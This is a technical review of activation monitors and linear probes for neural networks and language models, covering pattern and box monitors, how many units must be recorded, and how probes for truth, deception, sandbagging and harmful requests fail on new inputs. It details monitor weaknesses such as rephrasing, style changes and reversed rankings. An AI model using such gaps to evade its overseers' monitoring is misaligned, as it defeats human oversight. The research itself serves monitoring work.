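Their MNIST classifier got 1.19% of validation images wrong, or 119 in 10,000. The following figures are also per 10,000 images, calculated from the rates they publish.

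| γ | Warnings | Warnings on misclassified images | Share of errors caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 16% | 0.4% |

Raising γ makes each warning more likely to indicate a real mistake, but the monitor then misses most mistakes. At γ = 2, nearly a third of warnings correspond to mistakes, but 100 of the 119 mistakes trigger no warning. Cheng and colleagues stress that a warning is always "genuine", in the sense that the pattern really is outside the stored set. The network's answer can still be right in such cases, and the guarantee doesn't cover cases where the monitor gives no warning.

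They store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents sets of on-off strings compactly but becomes impractical beyond about 200 units. For larger layers, they watch only the units whose activations most affect the score of the class in question. They measure this effect with a gradient, which in the last layer before the output is usually just the weight connecting the unit to the class.

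"Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns" describes a monitor for stop signs alone, tested on German traffic signs and covering a quarter of the units in an 84-unit layer. At γ = 0, which requires an exact match to a recorded pattern, it warned on 32.92% of images, and the network had misclassified 10.13% of those. At γ = 3, which allows up to three units to differ, it warned on 4.58% of images, and the network had misclassified 54.54% of those.

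### A silent unit that triggers a warning

The same method fixes the h1 monitor without recording any more activations. Suppose a tester builds a pattern monitor from the four inputs with x3 = 0, treating "acts" and "does not act" as the two classes. The model acts only on 110, where h1 is active, so the set for "acts" contains only the pattern 1. The other three inputs put the pattern 0 in the set for "does not act".

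On input 001, h1 is silent but the model acts. The pattern 0 is not in the set for "acts", so with γ = 0 the monitor warns. It also warns on 011, so it catches both cases that the original alarm missed. The original alarm treated a silent h1 as a sign that nothing was wrong, but the monitor compares h1 with what the model did, so here a silent h1 is evidence of trouble.

With γ = 1, the monitor never warns, because one unit has only two states and allowing one mismatch makes both acceptable. Recording h3 as well would help. The stored pattern for "acts" would then be 10, and input 001 would produce 01, which differs in two places and so triggers a warning even at γ = 1.

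### Boxes and guaranteed tolerance

An on-off pattern doesn't record how active a unit is. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that instead stores the lowest and highest value each unit reached for a class. These ranges form a box, and the monitor warns if a new reading falls outside it. In the paper's worked example, one class has ranges of 0 to 0.04 and 0.27 to 0.39 for two units. An on-off monitor would accept a reading of (0.02, 0.9) because both units are on, as they are in several training examples. The box monitor would warn because 0.9 is far above the second unit's range.

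A box has the opposite weakness because it treats each unit separately. If two units each range from 0 to 1 but are never active together, their box still accepts (1, 1), whereas an on-off monitor with γ = 0 would warn. To reduce this problem, Henzinger and colleagues group the examples of a class into clusters and draw a box around each cluster.

Boxes also need much less computing time and memory. On MNIST, building a box monitor for four layers took 8 seconds, while building an on-off monitor for one layer took 48 seconds. The on-off version ran out of memory on a layer of 84 units.

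The researchers trained classifiers on some of a dataset's classes and then tested them on all of them, to see whether the monitor would reject images from the unfamiliar classes. Adding the familiar test images to the boxes necessarily removed the false alarms, because a box always contains the examples used to build it. More usefully, the monitor often still detected almost as many unfamiliar images as before. In a trial with five familiar and five unfamiliar digits, enlarging the original boxes by 9% was also enough to remove every false alarm.

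False alarms were a bigger problem outside standard datasets. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) reports that on a laboratory race track, small changes in lighting could trigger them. To prevent this, Cheng calculates, for each training input, the range of values that every monitored unit could take if the input changed by up to a chosen amount, Δ. The monitor stores "on" if the whole range is above the threshold, stores "off" if none of it is, and accepts either if the range straddles the threshold. The monitor then provably never warns on an input within Δ of a training input. A finer version records which of several intervals a unit's value falls in, instead of just on or off.

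This allows for variation more selectively than γ, which permits any unit to flip, however far it is from its threshold. If every input to the small network can drift by 0.1, the total feeding h1 on input 110 stays between 0.8 and 1.2, so h1 is always on. The monitor therefore still stores only that state for "acts" and still warns on 001.

On the race track, the change cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng reports that detection of darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same, but gives no detection rate. Some monitors he tried had no false alarms because they rarely gave warnings.

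### Errors with familiar patterns

No version of the monitor can catch an error if the reading matches one stored for the output the network chose. The readings it accepts also depend on the examples used to build it. If the tester had included 001 among those examples and considered the model's action correct, the set for "acts" would have contained both states of h1, and the monitor would never have warned. The monitor detects unfamiliar combinations of reading and output, which may or may not be undesirable.

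The comparison also misses some unfamiliar inputs. In the small network, it accepts 101 and 111, although no building input had x3 = 1. This is harmless here only because h1 still correctly predicts the model's behaviour.

The comparison also requires knowing which class an output belongs to. This is simple for a digit classifier, and for a language model that either calls a tool or doesn't. It is much harder for lying, because the operator usually wants to use the monitor to find out whether an answer is a lie.

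A familiar on-off pattern is reassuring only with a proof about the network. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for patterns that guarantee an output. They start with a full on-off pattern for a class and replace one entry at a time with "any", keeping each change only if verification software can still prove that every input with that pattern gets the right class. The resulting patterns involve far fewer units and cover much larger regions of possible inputs, but current software cannot complete such proofs for large image classifiers.

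In the small network, the pattern "h1 on, h3 any" guarantees that the model acts, but both units must be off to guarantee that it does not.

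## How many units have to be recorded

Cheng and colleagues' stop-sign monitor recorded a quarter of the units in one layer, and most language-model probes record a much smaller share of the network. These partial recordings would be enough if the unrecorded units mostly repeated the information in the recorded ones, as they often do on familiar inputs.

### Random subsets of a layer

The best evidence that recording a small share of units can be enough comes from image classifiers. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2023) reused networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, for other tasks, such as sorting the small pictures in CIFAR10 into ten classes. For each task, it compared a linear probe trained on all the units in the last layer before the output with probes trained on random subsets of those units. In ResNet50,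 which has 2,048 units in that layer, a probe on a random 20% of them came within 5% of the full-layer probe's accuracy on CIFAR10, and it made little difference which 20% were drawn.

They call this diffused redundancy and measure it with a score:

DR = 1 − f / n

Here n is the number of units in the layer, and f is the smallest number at which random subsets reach, on average, a chosen share δ of the full layer's accuracy. A DR of 0.9 means that an observer can discard a random 90% of the units and still reach that share. Nobody can try every subset, so Nanda and colleagues estimated DR from five random subsets at each of a few sizes. For ResNet50 with δ = 0.9, they found:

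| Task | Classes | DR | Units needed, out of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 0.90 | about 205 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 37 | 0.90 | about 205 |
| CIFAR100 | 100 | 0.50 | about 1,020 |
| Flowers | 102 | 0.20 | about 1,640 |

Recording 205 units is enough for CIFAR10 but loses more than a tenth of the full layer's accuracy on Flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes may need more units, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Flowers needs far more units than CIFAR100 and has almost the same number of classes.

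To find out why random subsets work, the study compared them with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Probes on random subsets of more than about 20% of the units did about as well as probes on the same number of top principal components. A random subset of that size therefore captures most of the variation that any set of that many numbers could capture.

A subset of units can capture nearly all the variance in a layer and still miss a rare feature, because rare features contribute little variance. A feature present on half of all inputs contributes about 2,500 times as much variance as an equally strong feature present on one input in 10,000 (0.5 × 0.5 against 0.0001 × 0.9999).

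Recording fewer units also reduces accuracy mainly on a few classes, as Nanda and colleagues found across all their models and tasks. With ten equally common classes, for example, an overall drop of five percentage points could come from a 50-point drop on one class and no change on the other nine. A monitor trained on ten kinds of deception could therefore lose the ability to detect one of them without this being apparent from its average score.

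Redundancy also depends on the width of the layer. When Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with narrower last layers, the redundancy gradually disappeared. In a layer of only eight units, a probe needed over 90% of them. Dropout hardly affected redundancy, although it is supposed to spread information across units.

### Many small recordings

Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019), in *Reverse Engineering Neural Networks from Many Partial Recordings*, tried to reproduce a network's outputs from part of one hidden layer. They trained two classifiers on MNIST digits, one with four hidden layers and one with seven. They then made a series of recordings, typically ten, each covering a random subset of one layer's units and all ten outputs. They filled in each missing unit with its average activation and trained a second network to predict the outputs from the completed recordings.

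The total number of recorded values was fixed, so recording more units meant recording fewer images. Subsets of about 20% of a layer gave nearly the same error as the whole layer. Much smaller subsets could also work if there were enough of them.

The 20% is the share of units recorded at any one time. Ten independent random subsets of that size would together cover about 89% of a layer (1 − 0.8^10), but a monitor that always reads the same units would cover only 20%. Arani and colleagues conclude that a small fixed subset is not enough to reconstruct the outputs, even for a task this simple.

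They also warn that handwritten digits have a much simpler structure than most real data, which may make their estimate too low. All their predictions were for MNIST digits, the same kind of image they had recorded, so the results don't show how well the reconstruction would work on anything else. When they applied the method to 172 neurons from a monkey's brain to predict the speed and direction of its hand, accuracy kept improving as they used more neurons, without levelling off.

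### A formula for the number of neurons

Neuroscientists can record only hundreds of neurons in circuits that contain millions or more. When they average these recordings over many trials, the activity usually varies along only a few dimensions. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) try to explain why and to calculate how many neurons need to be recorded.

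Their theory starts from the task. Suppose a monkey reaches for a target, and the reach takes 600 milliseconds. If the neurons' combined activity takes over 100 milliseconds to change appreciably, it can pass through only a few distinct patterns during the reach. The same reasoning applies to the direction of the reach, because similar directions produce similar activity. Gao and colleagues combine these limits in a quantity they call neural task complexity:

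NTC = C × (L1 × L2 × … × LK) / (λ1 × λ2 × … × λK)

The task has K parameters, such as time and direction. L is the range of a parameter, and λ is its correlation length, roughly how far it must change before the activity looks different. C is a constant, equal to 2/π for two parameters. One of their monkeys had correlation lengths of 126 milliseconds for time and 1.82 radians for direction, which gives:

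NTC = (2/π) × (600/126) × (2π/1.82) ≈ 10.5

Gao and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions in the averaged activity cannot exceed either the NTC or the number of recorded neurons. In this monkey, they measured 7.1 dimensions from 109 neurons. As the theory predicts, this number hardly changed when they discarded one third or two thirds of the neurons and repeated the analysis on parts of the task.

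Getting the number of dimensions right doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of the activity. For that, they give a second formula:

M = (K/ε²) × (c1 log NTC + c2 log N + c3)

M is the number of neurons to record, N is the number in the whole circuit, and c1, c2 and c3 are constants. ε is the largest fractional error allowed in the distance between any two activity patterns, relative to the distance measured from every neuron. If M is set by the formula, the error stays below ε for about 95% of random choices of neurons.

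Halving the error ε requires four times as many neurons. The size of the circuit, N, matters very little because it enters as log N, which rises by only 11% when N goes from 500 million neurons to 5 billion. For reaches in three dimensions, Gao and colleagues estimate a neural task complexity (NTC) of 25.4 and calculate that an error of 0.2 requires at least 300 neurons.

An earlier review, *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015), gives a shorter formula, M ≥ (1/ε) × K log(NTC). With a natural logarithm, this formula would require only 49 neurons in the same case. The 2017 version is the safer guide because the 2015 formula leaves out the constants and the size of the circuit, and divides by ε instead of ε².

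Both formulas describe averages over repeated trials, but a monitor has to work on a single conversation. Gao and Ganguli give rough conditions for single trials. If the activity has D dimensions, the number of neurons M and the number of training examples P must each exceed D, and so must the signal-to-noise ratio multiplied by √(MP). With 20 dimensions and a ratio of 0.1, MP must be above 40,000. Slightly more than 100 neurons and 400 examples would meet this condition, as would slightly more than 400 neurons and 100 examples.

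### When the unrecorded units are different

The theory assumes that unrecorded neurons are statistically similar to recorded ones. Gao and colleagues list several ways this can fail, such as when neurons in another part of the region respond to different things or when the circuit contains several types of cell. The theory also works best when each activity pattern is spread over many neurons. If the activity depends mainly on one neuron, any recording that leaves it out will be badly distorted.

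Manley, Demas and colleagues report in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling* that the number of dimensions keeps growing as they record more neurons. Gao and colleagues limit their theory to trial-averaged activity in a single well-mixed region, so this result does not necessarily contradict it. The result suggests that a plateau found in one region during one simple task may not extend to the whole cortex.

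The assumption fails for a rarely used pathway. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units, ten of which are active only on one rare kind of input. If the tests never include that input, all the measured activity comes from the other 990 units and may look simple enough that recording 100 units would suffice. A random sample of 100 would miss all ten rarely active units about 35% of the time. If the pathway ran through just one unit, the sample would miss it 90% of the time.

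Recording the whole layer would not solve this. The ten units are zero on every training input, so both common ways of fitting a probe give them a weight of zero. In the small network with h1 and h3, a probe trained only on inputs with x3 = 0 would give h3 a weight of zero for the same reason. Recording extra units helps only if the training data includes inputs that activate them.

### Superposition

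Redundancy means that many units carry the same information. Superposition is almost the opposite, in that a layer represents more features than it has units by using each unit for several features. A recording of only a few units can then miss information that the recorded units don't duplicate.

Suppose a layer with four units recognises six phrases, A to F. Each phrase switches on a different pair of units, and an observer records only units 1 and 3.

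| Phrase | Active units | Reading of units 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1 and 3 | 1, 1 |
| C | 1 and 4 | 1, 0 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 0, 1 |
| E | 2 and 4 | 0, 0 |
| F | 3 and 4 | 0, 1 |

All four units together distinguish every phrase. If only units 1 and 3 are recorded, A gives the same reading as C, D the same as F, and E the same as no phrase, so only B can be identified.

The observer can detect A by recording units 1 and 2 and adding their activations. The total is 2 for A and at most 1 for any other phrase. This works as long as only one phrase occurs at a time. If C and D occurred together, all four units would be active, and the total would be 2 even though A was absent, a problem researchers call interference.

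With 100 units, the same scheme can represent 4,950 phrases, one for each possible pair. Two units are still enough to detect any one phrase, but they have to be the two that represent it. A random 20 of the 100 would include both of them only about 4% of the time.

### Choosing the units

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for such units with sparse probing, which limits a linear probe to k units. They probed the feed-forward units of seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features of text.

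Trying every set of units is rarely practical, since there are about 1.4 billion ways to choose three from 2,048. Gurnee and colleagues therefore start by keeping the units whose average activation differs most between texts with the feature and texts without it. They train a probe on these units, drop those with the smallest weights, retrain it on the rest, and repeat until only the desired number, k, are left. For small k, they can also use a slower method that finds the provably best-fitting set of k units among those that passed the first filter.

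Some features could be detected from a single unit. Gurnee and colleagues found one unit that was active on French text and almost nothing else, and another that was active on the word "return" in the programming language Go but not in other languages. These units mostly respond to the general context of a passage and tend to be in the middle layers.

Compound words such as "social security" needed more than one unit. At first, one unit seemed to be enough for each of the 21 compounds tested, because it almost perfectly separated the full phrase from either of its words in other combinations. On a much wider range of text, however, each of these units also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three units separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination observed.

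They found a similar problem with a unit for the titles of scientific papers. It scored above 0.95 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. Yet paper titles accounted for less than half of the unit's activations in the data. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the negative examples to lower the score much.

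A probe may need several units to detect a feature even when that feature is not in superposition. For example, a model might represent a living female footballer with three separate units, one each for "living", "female" and "footballer". The probe would then need all three, even though none of them is shared between unrelated features.

A sparse probe can also leave out important units that duplicate the chosen ones on its training data. This means fewer units have to be recorded, but the observer will be reading the wrong unit on an input where the chosen unit is inactive and its duplicate is active.

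### Units, layers and positions in recent work

A probe can be accurate with very few recorded units if labels guide the choice of units. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, to detect text written by six other models. For each of the six, the study identifies 45 to 62 values, out of 9,216 recorded, that its selection method chose consistently. Probes on these values alone were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the study's main evaluation probes. The labels describe the text that BERT reads, so these results do not show how many units are needed to predict a model's own behaviour.

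Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, come closer to that by predicting whether a model is about to give a false answer. They record feed-forward units from every layer of three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, at the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins. Using 8,000 examples per model, they rank the units by how much their average contribution differs between true and false answers. They then keep the same units for two other sets of questions but train a new classifier on each.

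Probes on the selected units did about as well as probes on the same number of values from the residual stream. Random units were also competitive in large enough recordings, and careful selection helped mainly in very small ones. Derogar Odolou and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread across many units. Their finding extends the case for diffused redundancy from image classifiers to a behaviour of language models, although the probes still needed labelled examples from each new set of questions.

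*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports a similar spread for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A probe on the residual stream gave small weights to thousands of dimensions and a large weight to none. There was little reason to expect a few large weights, since no single coordinate of the stream is special.

A probe can put small weights on many units without needing all of them. If two units always have the same activation, a weight of 1 on one of them gives the same score as a weight of 0.5 on each. A penalty on squared weights favours the second option, because the squared weights then add up to 0.5 rather than 1. To find out how many units are necessary, an experimenter has to remove some and retrain the probe.

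The choice of layer and token can matter as much as the number of units. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tests probes on film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. When it averages over several token positions, accuracy is 71.0% at the third block of layers and between 83.1% and 84.7% at the middle, three-quarter and final blocks. Accuracy also falls as the model writes more. The figures below are for linear probes, averaged over four layers.

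| Model | End of prompt | 5th new token | 10th new token | 20th new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5% | 81.2% | 79.5% | 77.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 83.5% | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.2% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 77.4% |

Accuracy still declined with more complex probes. On Llama, the accuracy of the largest one, a small neural network, fell from 86.7% at the end of the prompt to 73.7% at the 20th new token.

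## Whether a probe keeps its meaning on new kinds of input

The film-review probes lost accuracy within 20 tokens of the prompt, even though the reviews and the task stayed the same. The change can be larger when the text comes from a different source, and a recorded unit may seem to represent something completely different.

Researchers often interpret a unit by running a large set of sentences through the model and reading the ones that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for the last layer of BERT with 624,712 sentences from four datasets. The top sentences for unit 221 had a different theme in each of three datasets, although the unit seemed easy to interpret from Quora questions alone. The Quora questions were about what songs mean, the sentences from Wikipedia were about events on particular dates, and those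 from novels were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Other units behaved similarly to unit 221. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held a unit's top sentences or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the pattern often depended on the dataset, and the average unit had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. The top sentences for random directions in the layer showed patterns about as often (82%).

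### Global and dataset-level directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by geometry. BERT gives similar activations to similar sentences, so ten sentences that lie close together tend to share a topic or a form. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the activation space, and the sentences farthest along a direction in one region differ from those farthest along it in another. They distinguish three ways in which a model can represent a concept:

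- A global concept has a direction along which it becomes more common, whatever the starting point.
- A dataset-level concept has such a direction too, but only within the region that one dataset occupies.
- A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which it steadily becomes more common.

To see how common the first two are, they took 915 words that appear often in all four datasets. For each unit, they sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Chance alone would produce such a trend for 1.7% of unit–word pairs in a single dataset. They found one for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so global directions exist, but fewer than one in ten of the trends within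 a dataset hold across all of them.

A few trends reverse between datasets. For 7.4% of pairs, the trend was steady in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. In about a fifth of these pairs, the word became more common with rising activation in one dataset but less common in the other, which left 5.9% of pairs with the same trend in both.

Only testing a probe on other data can show whether its direction is global or dataset-level. Fitting finds whichever direction best separates the labels in the training data, and a dataset-level direction can do that as well as a global one.

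### Probes that transferred

Truth was one of the first properties that researchers tested this way on a large scale. *How well do truth probes generalise?* used Llama-2-13b-chat, an older open model from Meta, and 18 datasets of questions and statements with known answers. It trained about 1,500 probes, each on one dataset, and tested them on the others. It scored each probe by "recovered accuracy", which is the probe's accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset.

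In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes recovered more than 80%. The best one recovered 92.8% on average, although it was trained only on questions about sorting encyclopaedia entries into categories. This suggests something close to a global direction for truth, at least in this model. However, the measure can overstate how well a probe generalises. If the best probe for a two-way question is right only 62.5% of the time, random guessing recovers 80% of that accuracy.

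A model might also represent what people are likely to write rather than what is true. To check this, the study tested the probes on common misconceptions, which are false but likely to be written. The study judged that 94.6% of the probes that recovered more than 80% were picking up more than likelihood.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, had clearer success using probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. All the training examples were synthetic. OpenAI's GPT-4o first generated a range of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then messages for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. The researchers discarded ambiguous examples and those that a simple word-count classifier could label from words such as "minor" or "trivial".

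The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B and were tested on six outside datasets, which included medical records, tool use and conversations about mental health. The average AUROC was above 0.91. The best designs all used every token of the conversation, and a probe on the last token alone did poorly.

The test was easier than real use in some respects. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned what GPT-4o labels "high-stakes", although human annotators largely agreed with the labels. The researchers also removed ambiguous cases from the test data and made half the remaining examples high-stakes. Even so, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%.

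Some of the errors were also easy to provoke. The probe flagged a message about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. It also erred in the other direction, giving a request for help with harassment a lower score when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary.

Deception probes have also had successes. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, report AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they trained several kinds of probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested them on cases where the model conceals insider trading, and on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. Logistic regression was best at separating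 deceptive responses from conversations unrelated to deception. A probe can do that partly by recognising the topic, so separating deceptive from honest responses in the same scenario is a harder test.

### Bombs and bread

Probes for harmful requests have a much worse record. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers on activations from the last token and last layer of seven open models. For each model, they combined harmless instructions from a dataset called Alpaca with harmful prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same datasets was at least 98.8%. They then tried three new datasets, one harmless (Dolly) and two harmful (HarmBench and AdvBench). These are the results for two of the models:

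| Model and harmful training set | Accuracy on same datasets | Dolly prompts wrongly flagged | HarmBench prompts caught | AdvBench prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

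These figures depend on one fixed threshold, so they aren't directly comparable with an AUROC. A probe could rank harmful prompts above harmless ones on new data and still miss nearly all the harmful ones because every score had dropped. But the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged harmless Dolly prompts more often than harmful ones, so at that threshold they did worse than random flagging.

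Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by asking GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless without changing their structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts correctly classed only 8% to 37% of the rewritten ones as harmless. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The probes had apparently learned how harmful requests in these datasets are phrased.

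The probes had also learned to respond to alarming words. On harmless questions containing them, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), the probes had false-positive rates of 40% to 80%.

The rewriting test can produce prompts in odd English, which may itself cause probe errors. GPT-4o had to choose replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, and one example answer it was given changed "launder money" to "lauder clothes".

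Two other results support the same conclusion, though. A classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases scored 84% to 100% on the original datasets, mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, were already 94% to 98% accurate. Near-perfect accuracy on these datasets therefore required very little understanding of harm.

### Deception probes that rank cases in reverse

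Phrasing is a problem for deception probes too, because most of their training data comes from telling a model to lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models using three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. In the first, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to answer factual questions truthfully or falsely. The second used role-play, and the third used answers that contradicted the model's estimated belief. The table shows each probe's AUROC on each dataset for the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters.

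| Trained on | Tested on false facts | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on false facts had an AUROC of 0.15 on contradicted beliefs, meaning it ranked the honest answer as more deceptive than the dishonest one in about 85% of pairs. Reversing the sign of its score would raise the AUROC to 0.85, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new kind of input to know that the sign was wrong.

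The study concludes that types of deception become more separate as models grow, but the evidence for a steady trend is weak. The average of the six transfer scores rises from 0.53 to 0.55 to 0.58 across the three smaller models, then falls to 0.42 for the largest. In a follow-up on the two larger models, retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the new dataset slightly lowered the average.

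In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples in the false-facts dataset, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and given the correct answer. The probe separated these examples from the honest ones as well as it separated actual lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. It was therefore detecting that the model had been told to lie, or perhaps an intention to lie that the model didn't carry out. The results are consistent with either explanation. If the probe detects the instruction, that would help explain the failures, because it would miss lies that a model tells without being instructed to.

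*One Probe Won't Catch Them All (2026)* takes the more favourable view. It trained probes on simple true and false statements, including 11 extra sets of facts on different subjects, tested them on ten richer deception datasets, and concluded that probes detect intent rather than particular content. If so, a probe should transfer more easily to a new subject than to a new kind of intent. The paper's title suggests using separate probes for different kinds of deception.

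*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors (2026)* compares eight earlier probes on role-play data and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. Developers presented some of them as deception probes but trained them on what amounts to a lie-detection task. The difference between deception and lying matters because someone can deceive with true statements.

Recent tests cover a wider range of lies. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes insider trading, games of persuasion and models trained to lie. One of these models has information about the user's gender but denies having it, and another gives false answers when a trigger appears. *The Geometry of Lies (2026)* uses the benchmark to test how probes trained on one dataset perform on the others. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench (2026)*, detectors often fail on the benchmark when applied to a new type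 of lie, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

### Text that the model did not write

Examples of a model choosing to deceive are rare, so researchers often train probes on off-policy text, meaning text that the model being probed did not write in the situation of interest. A person or another model may have written it. The activations then show how the model processes a lie in its input, which may differ from how it generates one.

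A probe is less likely to lose its meaning on new kinds of input if the behaviour it detects is visible in the words, as an insult is, whoever wrote it. But a deliberate mistake on a test can be identical to an honest one, and only the activations of the model that made it could distinguish them. Kirch and colleagues (2025) tested probes for eight behaviours in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* and found that deception probes lost the most AUROC when the domain of the data changed. They expect both deception and sandbagging probes to transfer poorly from off-policy data to real monitoring.

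The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* scored highly without access to the agents' own activations. It used activations from layer 27 of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model read transcripts from agents running on Google's Gemini, so whatever it detected must have been in the transcripts. This is useful for auditing, but it doesn't show that the probe would detect an intention that leaves no trace in the text.

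### What the successes have in common

Probes do not always transfer to new kinds of input, even when the topic is visible in the text. Probes for harmful requests fail to transfer, although the harm is usually plain from the prompt. High-stakes conversations and deception do fit a pattern in which probes transfer for visible topics and fail for hidden intentions.

McKenzie et al. and Wang et al. differ more in how they built their training data. McKenzie et al. trained their high-stakes probe on a wide range of situations and styles, after filtering out some of the easiest verbal clues. Wang et al. trained their harmful-request probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset, so the probes could use any difference between the two as a clue. The comparison isn't controlled, because the studies used different labels, classifiers and measures. But it suggests that a visible topic is not enough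 for a probe to keep its meaning on new kinds of input if the training data offers an easier way to separate the labels.

Changes of style give more direct evidence. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's. On the largest model, the false-facts probe's AUROC fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485. A new probe, trained with added examples in four of the styles, averaged 0.983 on the other four. The study concludes that the original failure was entirely due to narrow training data.

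The results support a weaker conclusion, because the second experiment also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. Most of the recovery came with that move. A probe trained at layer 34 without any styled examples already averaged 0.921 on the four unseen styles, and the varied data raised that average by only 0.062.

More varied training data does not always help. *Did you lie? (2026)* retrained an earlier lie detector on more varied datasets, and its median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. A few labelled examples from the setting where the probe will be used may help more. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes noticeably by adding 32 such examples.

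### Measuring angles to fixed examples

Another repair changes what the probe reads. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, usually 300 of them. They describe each new input by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors:

angle(u, v) = arccos( u·v / (|u| |v|) )

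Here u is the vector of activations for the new input, v is the vector for an anchor, and |u| and |v| are their lengths. If there are two units and the anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an input with activations (3, 4) makes angles of about 53° and 37° with the anchors. The probe receives those two angles instead of 3 and 4. In the main version of the method, u and v each contain the residual stream from every layer, joined into one long vector, so there is no need to choose a layer.

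The researchers originally wanted to move probes between models, whose activations have different coordinates, but they also tested transfer to new data on the same model. In one test, probes predicted from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether a model would solve a maths problem. When trained on the MATH problem set and tested on another set, GSM8K, the anchored probe had an AUROC of 0.753 and an ordinary probe had 0.630.

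About a third of that gap was already present on MATH, where the anchored probe scored 0.818 and the ordinary one 0.779. The anchored probe also used every layer, while the ordinary one used a single layer, so the angles may not explain all of the difference. Still, the anchored probe's score fell by 0.065 when the data changed, less than half the ordinary probe's drop of 0.149.

Anchors also helped with trivia questions, by as much as 0.131, but not with unsafe responses. For transfer between two safety datasets, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, the average was 0.779 with anchors and 0.783 without. Bakker and Louizos found that when the anchors came from the curated prompts in BeaverTails, the real conversations in Toxic-chat lay farther from them. Anchors may therefore work only for inputs that resemble at least some of them.

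### A bad probe or a missing signal

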